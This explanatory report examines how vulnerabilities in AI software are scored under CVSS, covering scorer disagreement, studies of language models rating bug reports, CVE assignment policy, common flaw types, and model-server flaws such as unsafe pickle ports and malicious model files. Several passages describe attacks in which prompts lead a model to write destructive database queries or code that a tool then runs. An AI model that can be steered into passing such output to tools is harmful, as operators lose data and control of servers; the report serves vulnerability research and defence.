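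VulnCheck and Red Hat may not have reached 8.8 independently. vLLM's developers had already published the same vector in a GitHub advisory in January, preserved as OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), and either organisation could have copied it. But VulnCheck classified the flaw as improper input validation (CWE-20) and Red Hat as an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), while NIST recorded that it had too little information to choose a type. Red Hat listed only three of its vLLM packages as affected, those for Amazon's, IBM's and Google's AI chips.

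The agreement on CVE-2026-9540 is weak evidence too. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* marks its score as preliminary and shows no score from NIST. VulDB published 3,878 records in 180 days, or about 21 a day, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9540 (GCVE-0-2026-9540)* (2026). The public description is too vague to tell whether the attack stops the service completely. If it does, availability should be High and the score 7.5.

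Even a single vector can appear with two scores. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-9540* shows VulDB's version 4.0 vector with a score of 6.9, while OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* shows the identical vector with 5.5. The vector includes a threat metric, which records that exploit code exists but nobody has reported an attack. Only the 5.5 accounts for this metric. Both scores are correct, but a company that compares them without reading the vector would think the scorers disagreed.

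CISA also assessed both flaws using SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a decision tree that leads to an action instead of a score. For CVE-2026-56340 it recorded no exploitation, an attack that is not automatable, and "total" technical impact, which is closer to VulnCheck's assessment than to NIST's. For CVE-2026-9540 it recorded public exploit code, an automatable attack, and "partial" impact. CVE-2026-9540 is therefore easier to use against many targets, even though its CVSS score is lower.

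### How often scorers disagree

*Who to Trust?*, Baines's analysis for VulnCheck, covers 120,000 CVEs with version 3 scores in the NVD, from before NIST stopped routinely giving second scores. Almost 25,000 had one score from NIST or another primary source and a second from elsewhere, usually the supplier. The two scores conflicted in about 56% of these cases. For example, NIST gave one Microsoft flaw 9.1 and Microsoft gave it 7.5, and neither explained the difference.

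A conflict between scores doesn't show which is right, so Baines also looked for metrics with only one correct answer. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's code runs in the browser of someone who visits a web page. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the victim's browser send a request to another site. Both need the victim to do something, so User Interaction must be Required. The primary source, nearly always NIST, got this wrong in 1.1% of cases and the secondary sources in 15%. VulnCheck sells corrected scores, so it gains from finding errors, but the result favours NIST's scores, which have become scarcer. The comparison covers only one metric for two kinds of flaw, and NIST makes mistakes elsewhere. Baines found that it had scored a flaw in Webmin, a server administration tool, at 9.8 instead of 7.2 because it missed that the attacker has to log in.

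NIST runs its own checks on CNAs. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/16/2026* (2026) compares the metric values NIST's analysts chose for 40 CVEs with VulnCheck's. The two agreed on 249 of 320 values (77.8%), but they agreed on all eight metrics for fewer than five of the 40 CVEs. If NIST now mostly rescores CVEs whose scores look doubtful, this sample may overstate the usual disagreement.

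At least 15 times, NIST changed VulnCheck's rating of attack complexity from High to Low, usually because it saw no race condition, secret or interception that would justify High. In other cases, NIST chose the more severe value because the record lacked detail. For example, it changed the attack vector from Local to Network, and it raised harm to availability to High because the record listed "no limiting factors". Yet for the vLLM flaw, it left out a harm that the record described as possible. NIST seems to assume that a harm is total once a record establishes it, but to disregard one described only as possible. A CNA that interprets short descriptions differently will keep arriving at different scores.

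*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether analysts agree when given the same description. The survey gave 196 people who use CVSS at work four flaws each to score under version 3.1. It focused on three metrics that experienced analysts had found troublesome, and used FIRST's worked examples as the correct answers.

| Flaw | Metric | What participants chose |
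|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | About 60% Local (correct), 40% Network |
| Malicious web content in Google Chrome | Attack vector | About 70% Network (correct), 30% Local |
| Cross-site scripting through a link the victim clicks | User interaction | 76% Required (correct) |
| Cross-site scripting stored on a page | User interaction | 58% Required (correct) |
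| All five flaws tested for scope | Scope | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed |

The split on scope was nearly the same for every flaw, whether or not scope had changed, and agreement was barely better than chance. Version 4.0 has no scope metric, but analysts still have to draw the same boundary between systems. The confusion over the PDF is more relevant to model servers, because analysts face the same choice with a malicious model file, and that choice can determine whether the score is 7.8 or 8.8.

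Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed in with two new ones. For 68% of them, the severity band of at least one flaw changed. For stored cross-site scripting, 13 of 32 people chose a different band the second time. Different facts or commercial interests cannot explain these changes, because the same person scored the same flaw both times.

Consulting FIRST's documents while scoring made people more accurate, but more years of using CVSS did not. About 30% of participants had never read the documents, and the median assessment took five minutes. When Wunder and colleagues asked what the availability metric covers, 57% wrongly included the availability of data. These percentages are not error rates for CVSS as a whole, because the participants were volunteers, many recruited through mailing lists, online forums and news articles, and the flaws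 were deliberately awkward ones. They do show that two people reading a definition differently is often enough to explain a one-point difference between their scores.

### Scoring by language model

Bug bounty programmes now receive more reports than people can easily sort, and some of the organisations that handle them are considering using language models. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software. The supplier and the researcher had agreed a CVSS vector for each report. The models read the full reports and gave scores.

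The best model with the best prompt chose the right severity band for 49.58% of the 240 reports. Always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Extra training on similar reports raised the best result to 56.25%, though the researchers had picked that training set-up using the same 240 reports. Most wrong ratings were too high, and every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 Low flaws correctly.

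Feng and colleagues identified three causes of the scoring errors. First, the models treated harm that a report called possible as if it had happened. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and the researcher added that this could be used to plant a login key. The agreed vector had no loss of confidentiality, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss High. Second, the models took serious damage as proof that scope had changed. Third, they assumed the worst case when a report lacked details. A Low score requires evidence that nothing worse can happen, which bounty reports rarely contain, partly because researchers earn more for severe flaws.

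The eight models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current models. The study tried newer models on only four reports. Claude Opus 5.5, given a calculator and the CVSS specification, did all the arithmetic correctly, which some older models had not. But for one report, about changing an account's email address, it assumed the attacker could take over the account, though the report didn't include that claim, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers reorganised the report to separate claims from observed effects, the model scored the flaw 4.2.

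The published scores for that email flaw were 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 in the NVD, so a model can't match both. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports. In an earlier study that Feng and colleagues cite, GPT-5 matched the published value for about 79% of metrics across more than 31,000 CVEs. NIST and VulnCheck matched each other on 77.8%. The samples are too different for a strict comparison, but a model that copied published scores perfectly would also copy their inconsistencies. Automation could still make scoring more consistent, because a supplier can run the same model with the same written policy on every report and use ordinary software to calculate the score from the vector.

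### Which flaws get a CVE at all

Some flaws have a score but no CVE. vLLM's makers published an advisory on 8 January 2026 that scored a flaw 8.8, but the flaw had no CVE until VulnCheck assigned one on 20 June. Anyone who relied on CVE records missed it for five months. vLLM's makers may have seen no need for a new identifier because an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-62164, had the same cause. The first fix for that flaw had only switched the embeddings feature off by default, and the January advisory describes the proper repair as "enhanced protection" for the earlier CVE. CNAs have counting rules for deciding whether a problem needs one identifier or several, and VulnCheck treated the remaining problem as a separate flaw. OpenClaw's makers have also published advisories without CVEs.

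For hosted services, whether a flaw gets a CVE depends largely on the supplier's policy. Microsoft published one for EchoLeak, a flaw in its hosted Copilot assistant, though OpenAI usually wouldn't reserve an identifier in such a case. EchoLeak then received two different scores. A missing record does less harm for a hosted service than it would for vLLM, because customers usually have nothing to install when a supplier repairs its own servers. But without those records, the catalogue can't show how often hosted services fail.

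Suppliers sometimes reply that a reported flaw is a design choice. A CNA can reject an identifier if the report doesn't qualify. If the CNA assigns one and the supplier objects, the record can carry a "disputed" tag, as it does for a missing login check in Ray, a framework for running AI work across many machines. The tag doesn't remove the score. CVE-2026-9540 has neither a tag nor an advisory from vLLM's makers. The references in Tenable's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) include VulDB's own pages, an issue and a proposed fix on vLLM's GitHub, and a blog post about diagnosing slow responses. Readers can't tell from these whether vLLM's makers regard the problem as a security flaw or a performance bug.

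AI companies are about to make such decisions more often, because their models can find flaws faster than CNAs can process them. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which these companies would become CNAs for flaws they find in other people's software. A company must supply evidence that others can reproduce and have a human validate each finding. If the supplier of the software is a CNA, the company may not assign an identifier. Otherwise, it must contact the supplier and wait 72 hours to see whether another CNA acts. The pilot also encourages companies to propose fixes and to have their models attempt an SSVC analysis, since a score alone may not help people who face many new records.

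Under the pilot, companies also shouldn't assign a CVE when an operator could technically expose the faulty code to untrusted input, but the supplier doesn't support such a set-up or the set-up has no "meaningful real-world security relevance". The CVE Program suggests asking the model whether a vulnerable set-up is "guaranteed or even likely".

This is stricter than the reasonable worst case that CVSS assumes. It should prevent many theoretical flaws from getting CVEs, but it relies on someone knowing how people really run the software. If a participating company found a way to take over a vLLM worker through a port that operators are supposed to keep private, it could reasonably conclude that exposing the port was unsupported and assign no CVE. A CNA outside the pilot might publish the same flaw and score it 9.8, assuming that attackers can reach the port from the internet.

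## Which kinds of flaw are most common in AI software?

AI software mostly has the same kinds of flaw as other software. The most common are injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's text as code or commands, and path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the folder the program is supposed to use. Neither the CVE catalogue nor GitHub's advisory database marks which products are AI software, so researchers have to decide which products to count, and their rankings differ partly because they choose different products.

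### What 295 GitHub advisories describe

Shifat and colleagues searched the GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words that suggest a language model. They used general terms such as "llm" and "embeddings", names of vendors and models such as OpenAI and Mistral, and names of tools such as vLLM, Ollama and LangChain (a library for building applications on top of models). The search returned 295 advisories for 133 packages. Together, the advisories carried 99 different CWE labels, and the table lists the ten most common.

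| Weakness | Times listed | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 | The program runs an attacker's text as program code. |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 | The program puts an attacker's text into a command, and the text changes what the command does. |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 22 | The program rebuilds objects from data it hasn't checked, and the data can make it run code. |
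| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 | As for CWE-77, but the command goes to the operating system. |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 | A web page includes an attacker's script, which then runs in a visitor's browser. |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 | An attacker supplies a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. |
| Inefficient regular expression (CWE-1333) | 14 | A text-matching pattern takes extremely long on certain inputs. |
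| Allocation without limits (CWE-770) | 12 | The program sets no cap on the memory or other resources that requests can claim. |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | 11 | An attacker makes the program use up its memory, processor time or disk space. |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 11 | An attacker's text becomes part of a database query. |

No single label dominates. Even code injection appears on only 8% of the advisories. The order also depends on how finely one divides the labels. If the two kinds of command injection counted as one, they would lead with up to 41 advisories, and the three labels for resource exhaustion would together come next with up to 37. (The true totals may be lower, because one advisory can carry several labels.)

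Missing authentication (CWE-306), which means letting anyone use a sensitive function without logging in, isn't in the top ten. That is a little surprising, because operators often run model servers without a login. But when a product offers a login and the operator leaves it off, that may not count as a flaw in the product.

Shifat and colleagues list severities separately for each package registry, the public sites from which developers download code. The next table adds them up.

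| Severity | PyPI (Python) | npm (JavaScript) | Four other registries | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 31 | 24 | 4 | 59 | 20% |
| High | 69 | 50 | 14 | 133 | 45% |
| Moderate | 53 | 18 | 15 | 86 | 29% |
| Low | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 6% |

The total is 296, one more than the number of advisories, perhaps because one advisory covers packages in two registries. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them.

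The share of Critical flaws in AI software looks high. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) studied 469 GitHub advisories whose fixes showed signs of work by AI coding agents. Of these, 49 (10%) were rated Critical and 200 (43%) High. The Critical share is about half of what Shifat and colleagues found for AI software, while the High share is nearly the same. The comparison is rough because most of the 469 advisories date from 2026 and they aren't a representative sample of GitHub.

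### The same flaws, sorted by risk

A CWE label describes the mistake in the code but not how an attacker reaches it. To study how attackers reach these mistakes, Shifat and colleagues first excluded advisories for packages unrelated to language models. They then drew 100 of the remaining 260 advisories at random and sorted them using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. One advisory could fall under several risks.

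Supply chain risks, which OWASP defines as those from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies, applied to 44 of the 100. Excessive agency, where a model has too much autonomy or too many permissions, applied to 20, and prompt injection to 18. Disclosure of sensitive information and unbounded consumption of resources applied to 17 each, and unsafe handling of a model's output to 12. Poisoned data or models applied to seven, and weaknesses in stored embeddings to one. The annotators found no leaked system prompts. They also found no misinformation, which is unsurprising because a false statement by a model doesn't normally qualify for an advisory.

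Two annotators labelled all 100 advisories separately, then resolved their disagreements. Their initial agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently. The gap between the two is not a concern, because kappa tends to be lower when most categories are rare, as they are here. Both figures show that two members of one team could apply the same written instructions consistently, but another team might define the categories differently.

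This matters most for the supply chain category. Its advisories carried dozens of CWE labels, most often operating-system command injection (nine) and missing authentication (six). Many seem to describe ordinary flaws in a package that other developers build on, with no sign that anyone had compromised the package. Nearly any flaw in a library would fit a category read this broadly, so the 44% figure is little help in understanding how the attacks work.

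Command injection (CWE-77) was the most frequent label for both excessive agency (eight of 20 advisories) and prompt injection (five of 18). The same label also covers attacks in which an attacker sends a malicious request directly to a server. A security team therefore can't tell from the label whether the attacker enters the command or has to get a model to generate it.

GitHub's advisory format has no field for the model's role in a flaw, so readers can learn it only from the written description, which may not mention the model. Shifat and colleagues had to go through the documentation of all 133 packages to learn which were connected to language models, and 33 had no real connection. A company that wanted a list of every flaw an attacker could reach through its AI assistant would have to do the same kind of reading.

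### Larger collections

Other researchers started from a list of products instead of keywords. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, picked 567 popular open-source repositories, from training tools to chat interfaces, and found 529 usable reports of flaws in 77 projects. Shen, Dai and colleagues, in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, took the 50 agent applications with the most stars on GitHub and found 221 flaws. They searched public bug reports as well as CVE records, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

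LLMSCBench is larger, but it counts CVEs in the libraries that applications use, directly or through other libraries. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) started with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and applications, and found 1,229 CVEs in the libraries those applications use. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) looked only for flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol, and confirmed 24 up to February 2026.

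| Collection | Flaws | Leading types | Critical or High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 | Code injection 8%, command injection 7%, unsafe deserialisation 7% | 65% |
| Wang and colleagues | 529 | Path traversal 23%, injection of all kinds 17%, access control 14% | – |
| Shen and colleagues | 221 | Code injection 22%, path traversal 18%, authentication and authorisation 16% | 74% |
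| Ma and colleagues (LLMSCBench) | 1,229 | No ranking | 66% |
| He and colleagues | 24 | Command injection 29%, path traversal 21%, remote code execution 17% | 88% |

Injection and path traversal are near the top of every ranking. Access control comes third in two collections and is missing from Shifat and colleagues' top ten, but much of that difference comes from how the studies grouped CWE labels. Wang and colleagues put several access control labels into one category, and Shen and colleagues merged 58 labels into 14 types, while Shifat and colleagues counted every label separately.

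The difference in unsafe deserialisation is more likely to be real. This flaw ties for second place among the GitHub advisories, and Wang and colleagues found 28 cases in the loading of model files alone, while Shen and colleagues found three in total. Agent applications usually send requests to a model that runs elsewhere, so they have less need to open model files than a model server or a training tool does. Unsafe deserialisation is therefore a bigger concern for someone who runs model servers than for someone who runs only agents.

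The LLMSCBench severities, which cover 1,144 of its 1,229 flaws, are close to those of Shifat and colleagues. The similarity means little because LLMSCBench measures the flaws that AI applications inherit from the software beneath them. The library with the most Critical flaws in the collection is Pillow, which processes images and is much older than today's language models. The ranking of flaw types also changes among these dependencies. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) reports that denial of service, in which an attacker stops a program from working, is the most common type in the packages that language-model projects depend on.

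None of these collections records how many machines have a flaw. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this for 21 projects by checking the version numbers of 63,243 services reachable on the public internet. They found that 45.6% ran a version with at least one remotely exploitable flaw. Three products (Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify) accounted for 91.6% of the vulnerable services. An ordinary flaw in one of these products could be present on more machines than all the flaws in a less popular project.

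### Old flaws in new places?

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding mistake in AI software, and the other collections seem to support them. But the method makes this result likely, because the person who writes an advisory picks a label from an existing list, so a new kind of flaw will often get the nearest old label. Labels can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues found that CVE-2024-23752 was labelled as missing authorisation when it was a code injection flaw.

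Keyword searches return records for software unrelated to AI. He et al. began with 119 CVE records that matched "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol". After they removed duplicates and withdrawn or empty records, 108 remained, and 72 of those were not about the protocol. "MCP" also appears in records about chips, Linux drivers and industrial control systems. The top ten in Shifat et al. includes 35 advisories for unrelated packages. These probably didn't distort the ranking much, because command injection, unsafe deserialisation and code injection also lead in the sample of 100, which excludes those packages. Relevant advisories that use none of the keywords are harder to check for, because they never enter the count.

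Bug bounties have a greater effect on which flaws get recorded. Of the 529 flaws that Wang and colleagues analysed, 348 came from Huntr, a bug-bounty platform. Bounty hunters look at products covered by bounties and for the kinds of flaw they already know how to find and prove. Tools for monitoring and managing models had 124 recorded flaws in 11 projects, against 21 in nine model-serving projects. Model servers may have been safer, or fewer people may have looked at them. Either explanation could also apply to the hundreds of repositories in which Wang and colleagues found no flaws to count.

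Attention has also shifted since these researchers collected their data. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed GitHub advisories between January and 23 September 2026, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the previous three years. The agent OpenClaw alone had 629, more than twice the number in Shifat and colleagues' entire dataset. A ranking of AI flaws for 2026 could therefore differ considerably, and a single heavily examined project could determine the order.

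Some flaws are missing from CVE records because a project's maintainers don't regard them as flaws. LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, has a tool that turns a plain-English question into a database query. An attacker can ask the model for a query that deletes a table, and the tool will run it. When someone reported this, a developer replied that such flaws are "generally not eligible for bounty or CVE", and that people who build on the library must use the feature safely. This flaw did get a CVE, but others like it may not. Such policies would keep out of the records the very flaws that involve a model, making AI software look more conventional than it is.

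How often a model plays a part depends heavily on the software. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on LLMSCBench, report in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* that only 11 of its 1,229 flaws need a model in the attack. (For their own collection, LiLCVE, they found 41 such flaws among 2,888 records.) The table compares this result with the nearest equivalents in the other studies.

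| Collection | What the researchers counted | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSCBench | Attack needs a model | 11 of 1,229 | 0.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Program trusts a model's output | 24 of 529 | 4.5% |
| Shifat and colleagues | Prompt injection | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Shen and colleagues | Model's output goes unchecked into a tool | 52 of 221 | 24% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable because the definitions differ. They are also lower than some of the headline figures in the same studies, which use broader definitions. Wang and colleagues classify 18.5% of the flaws they studied as specific to language models, but they include malicious model files, which can cause harm before the model produces any output. Shen and colleagues classify 37.1% as specific to agents, including flaws in how an application fetches and searches documents. Even on the narrower counts, the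 share rises from about one in a hundred among general libraries to about one in four among agent applications. "Old flaws in new places" therefore describes the libraries well but leaves out about a quarter of the flaws in agent applications.

The standard fix for ordinary SQL injection is to keep the caller's text separate from the query, but that doesn't help a tool whose purpose is to run whatever query the model writes. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem in a LangChain module that answered questions by running Python code from the model. Several times, its developers blocked the dangerous operations they knew of and researchers found ways around the block. The developers eventually conceded that such a filter could never be complete and moved the module into a package marked as experimental. Across the whole collection, developers had tried and failed to fix 43 flaws, and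 in 24 of these the attack got the model to pass something harmful to a tool.

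## How are flaws in model servers scored?

Attackers can exploit most flaws in model servers while the server is loading a model, reading a request or passing messages between its own processes, without the model doing anything. CVSS can describe these attacks much as it would attacks on a web server. Scores still range from 3.1 to 10.0, partly because the flaws differ in how much harm they can do. But a surprising amount of the variation comes from what analysts assume about the set-up, such as who can reach a port or whether callers need a key.

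### Ports that run whatever arrives

A large deployment spreads one model over several machines. Some may process the prompts while others generate the answers, which is called disaggregated serving. Processing a prompt produces a large store of intermediate results, the key-value (KV) cache, which the machines generating the answer need. The processes on these machines therefore keep sending each other requests, pieces of the cache and the location of each piece.

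Developers often write these messages in pickle, Python's built-in format for turning objects into bytes. Pickle is convenient because it can handle nearly any Python object without extra code. It stores instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include calls to functions. Python follows these instructions as it reads the bytes, so anyone who can send pickled data to a program that reads it can run commands on that program's machine.

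LMDeploy, an open-source model server, unpickled each message from another machine before checking that it was of the expected type, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*. The check came too late to stop malicious code from running during unpickling. VulnCheck scored the flaw 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0.

LMCache, open-source software that stores KV caches for model servers such as vLLM, had a similar flaw. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server that the workers contact over the network. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that this server required no login and unpickled part of a message before checking the message's type. An attacker who can reach the port can run code by sending one message. The code runs with the privileges of the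 LMCache process, which is root in the project's official containers.

The security company JFrog found the flaw and disclosed it on 7 October 2026, when no fix was available, as CVE-2026-105192 with a score of 9.8. Version 0.5.6 fixed it nine days later, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), an entry in a threat-intelligence database. The new version replaces pickle with a format that accepts only approved types of data, and its containers no longer run as root. The entry labels the flaw as missing authentication (CWE-306), so a count of unsafe deserialisation flaws by CWE label would leave it out.

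Three other model servers have had similar holes:

| Flaw | Cause | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LightLLM, CVE-2026-90919 | The configuration server unpickles the first message from any caller. | 9.3 (version 4.0) |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-32444 | The link to Mooncake, which moves KV caches between machines, unpickles messages from any caller. | 10.0 or 9.8 (version 3.1) |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | The RPC server, which lends a machine's processor to other machines, can write outside the memory set aside for a request. | 9.3 (version 4.0) |

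All three vectors, like LMCache's, describe a low-complexity attack over the network that needs no privileges or user interaction and fully compromises the vulnerable system. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) gives the LightLLM vector, which VulnCheck assigned.

The two severity ratings for the vLLM flaw differ only in scope. OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025), a copy of the GitHub advisory, lists a changed scope and a score of 10.0, while OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) lists an unchanged scope and a score of 9.8. The flaw doesn't affect installations that don't use Mooncake.

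The llama.cpp flaw is a memory error, not a pickle flaw. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes its result as a crash or code execution. Memory errors are usually harder to exploit than pickle, which runs code by design, but both get identical version 4.0 vectors here. If the analyst had counted only the crash, as NIST did for the embeddings flaw in vLLM, the score would have been 8.7.

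Developers also copy code from each other's projects, including any mistakes in it. BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution* reports that researchers at Oligo Security found the same unsafe use of pickle in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve. The vLLM flaw scored 8.0, the TensorRT-LLM flaw scored 8.8, and the Max Server flaw had a CVE but no score.

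### Is it fair to score a private port as public?

Operators are not supposed to expose these ports to the internet. LMCache's server listens only on its own machine by default, and JFrog's 9.8 score is for a server that an operator has bound to an address other machines can reach. A vector for a network attack that requires no privileges might therefore seem to describe an operator's mistake.

For LMCache, though, it is reasonable to assume that the server accepts connections from other machines. When a flaw depends on a setting, analysts assume the setting is on unless, for example, the maker advises against it. LMCache can't share a cache between machines if its server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, made the server listen on every network interface, so an operator who copied it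 was following the maker's guidance.

vLLM operators had even less choice, and a careful one could still have ended up with an open port. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* reports that in CVE-2025-29783, an earlier flaw in the same link, the sockets listened on every interface and operators could not restrict them to a private network. A different vLLM port had a setting for a private address, but the underlying PyTorch library listened on every interface anyway. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* records the fix, which made vLLM respect the setting.

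The 9.8 is still a poor description of many real installations. The next table applies the version 3.1 formula to LMCache in different set-ups.

| Where the LMCache server listens | Change to the vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An address reachable from the internet | None | 9.8 |
| A closed network between the machines | Adjacent attack vector | 8.8 |
| Its own machine only (the default) | Local attack vector, low privileges | 7.8 |

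A copy of LMCache that runs inside a single vLLM process doesn't open the port, so this attack can't reach it. Operators can check one setting to find out which row applies, which is more useful than knowing the published score. Even 8.8 shouldn't be very reassuring, because an attacker who takes over any machine that the firewall lets through can run code on the cache server too.

Some analysts have factored the private network into the base score. OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) lists CVE-2025-29783 at 9.0, with an adjacent attack vector, low privileges required and a changed scope. The adjacent vector is defensible for a link between machines in one cluster, but the low privileges rating is harder to defend because the port didn't require a login. The analyst may have counted access to the private network as a privilege, but the attack vector already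 accounts for that.

Six weeks later, CVE-2025-32444 came out for the same link, with a network attack vector and no privileges required. Neither change reflects a difference in what the attacker can do after connecting. With scope set to "Unchanged", the older vector would score 8.0 and the newer one 9.8, so an analyst's view of a private network can change the score by 1.8 points.

### Malicious model files

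An attacker can also publish a model and wait for someone to load it. The attacker controls the file but needs a victim to choose it, and the scores differ mainly in how scorers account for the victim's role.

llama.cpp reads models in GGUF, a format that holds a model's numbers together with a description of them. Unlike a pickle file, a GGUF file doesn't tell the reader to call functions, so an attacker has to exploit a mistake in the code that reads it. In CVE-2026-27940, a crafted file makes llama.cpp miscalculate how much memory to set aside, and data from the file then spills into neighbouring memory. The flaw scores 7.8.

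A model file can include a chat template, a short piece of code that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. SGLang processed this template without a sandbox when it handled requests to rank documents, so a malicious template could run code on the server. This flaw, CVE-2026-5760, scores 9.8.

Both flaws can give the attacker control of the server, so the two-point gap between their scores must come from the metrics for how the attacker gets in. Under CVSS version 3.1, only one combination of base metrics gives 9.8, and it includes a network attack vector and no user interaction. A flaw exploited through a malicious file usually scores 7.8, with a local attack vector and user interaction required.

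| Attack vector | User interaction | Score with full harm |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Required | 7.8 |
| Local | None | 8.4 |
| Network | Required | 8.8 |
| Network | None | 9.8 |

The network attack vector makes sense for SGLang because it can download a model by name from Hugging Face. SGLang itself then receives the file over the network, which meets FIRST's test for choosing Network. The rating of no user interaction is more doubtful, because the attack can't begin until an operator loads the attacker's model. If user interaction were marked as required, the flaw would score 8.8.

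llama.cpp can download models by name as well. An analyst who had that use in mind could choose Network for its flaw, which would also bring it to 8.8. The difference between a High and a Critical rating here probably says more about how two analysts pictured the victim than about the two programs.

vLLM's CVE-2026-41523 adds another condition. vLLM used a Python "assert" statement to stop a model from loading code it shouldn't. Programmers use these statements to catch their own errors during testing, and Python skips them when someone runs it in optimised mode. The NVD describes the result as code execution on the server by anyone who publishes a malicious model, but only in that mode. The flaw affected versions before 0.22.0.

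Corgea, a security company that lists 100 vLLM advisories, shows a score of 7.5 for this flaw. It gives no vector, but full harm over a network scores 7.5 if attack complexity is high and user interaction is required. If that is the vector, someone counted the unusual Python mode as attack complexity. Under FIRST's rule on settings, a reasonable setting shouldn't count towards complexity, and the score would then be 8.8 again. The flaw doesn't affect operators who never use optimised mode, so neither score is useful to them.

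It is hard to tell how common such flaws are. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested llama.cpp's GGUF reader with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many altered inputs to try to make it fail. The fuzzer caused no crashes in 24 hours and more than 12 million attempts, and llama.cpp rejected every malformed file the researchers built by hand. They limit this result to the inputs they tried. The reader has had serious flaws, including CVE-2026-27940, and one day of fuzzing can't rule out others.

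### Attacks through ordinary requests

If a flaw is in the public interface, attackers can exploit it without reaching an internal port or getting a victim to load their model. Many current models accept images, audio and video, so a model server has to decode files from strangers, and decoding media has long been a source of memory errors.

CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM combines two mistakes. When a caller sent an invalid image, vLLM returned an error message that included a memory address. A separate flaw in a decoder for JPEG 2000 images let an attacker overwrite memory. Operating systems normally make such attacks harder by placing a program's data at random addresses, but according to the NVD, the leaked address cuts the attacker's search from four billion guesses to about eight. An attacker who controls only the media in a request can then run code on the server.

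GitHub scored this flaw 9.8 by rating the whole chain of flaws an attacker would use together, which FIRST allows. The leaked address alone would deserve a much lower score. vLLM's developers later found that their fix had missed a second route, which imitates Anthropic's API and whose error messages still revealed addresses. Corgea lists this remaining leak, CVE-2026-54236, at 5.3, the score for a small loss of confidentiality and no other harm. The same programming mistake therefore scores 9.8 or 5.3 depending on whether the analyst includes a decoder flaw that lets the attacker exploit it.

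In CVSS 3.1, having to get past randomised memory makes attack complexity high, which would lower the score here from 9.8 to 8.1. But eight guesses are so few that low complexity seems right. Corgea has two entries for CVE-2026-115915, a newer vLLM flaw involving EPS images, and scores one at 8.1 and the other at 9.8, the same difference that a change in attack complexity would make.

#### Requests to the inside

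Callers can also give vLLM a web address to download the image from. To stop them from pointing it at private machines, vLLM can restrict which hosts it contacts. In CVE-2026-24779, vLLM read the address with two libraries that handled backslashes differently, so an attacker could write an address that passed the check as one host but led the server to another. This is called server-side request forgery, because the attacker gets the server to make a request they couldn't make themselves.

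According to the NVD, the attacker could scan the internal network and contact other containers. In llm-d, a system for running vLLM across many machines, they could send a management service false reports about the state of the cache and make the system unstable. These harms mostly affect machines other than the one with the flaw.

GitHub's score is 7.1, which matches a vector with low privileges required, full loss of confidentiality, a small loss of availability and an unchanged scope. With a changed scope, the same values would score 8.5, and CVSS version 4.0 would record the harm under subsequent systems. But an analyst would still have to guess what is on the internal network, and a vLLM server next to an unprotected database puts more at risk than one with nothing around it. Corgea lists two related vLLM flaws at 5.4 and 6.5, although the one at 6.5 also lets the caller read files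 on the server.

#### Requests without a key

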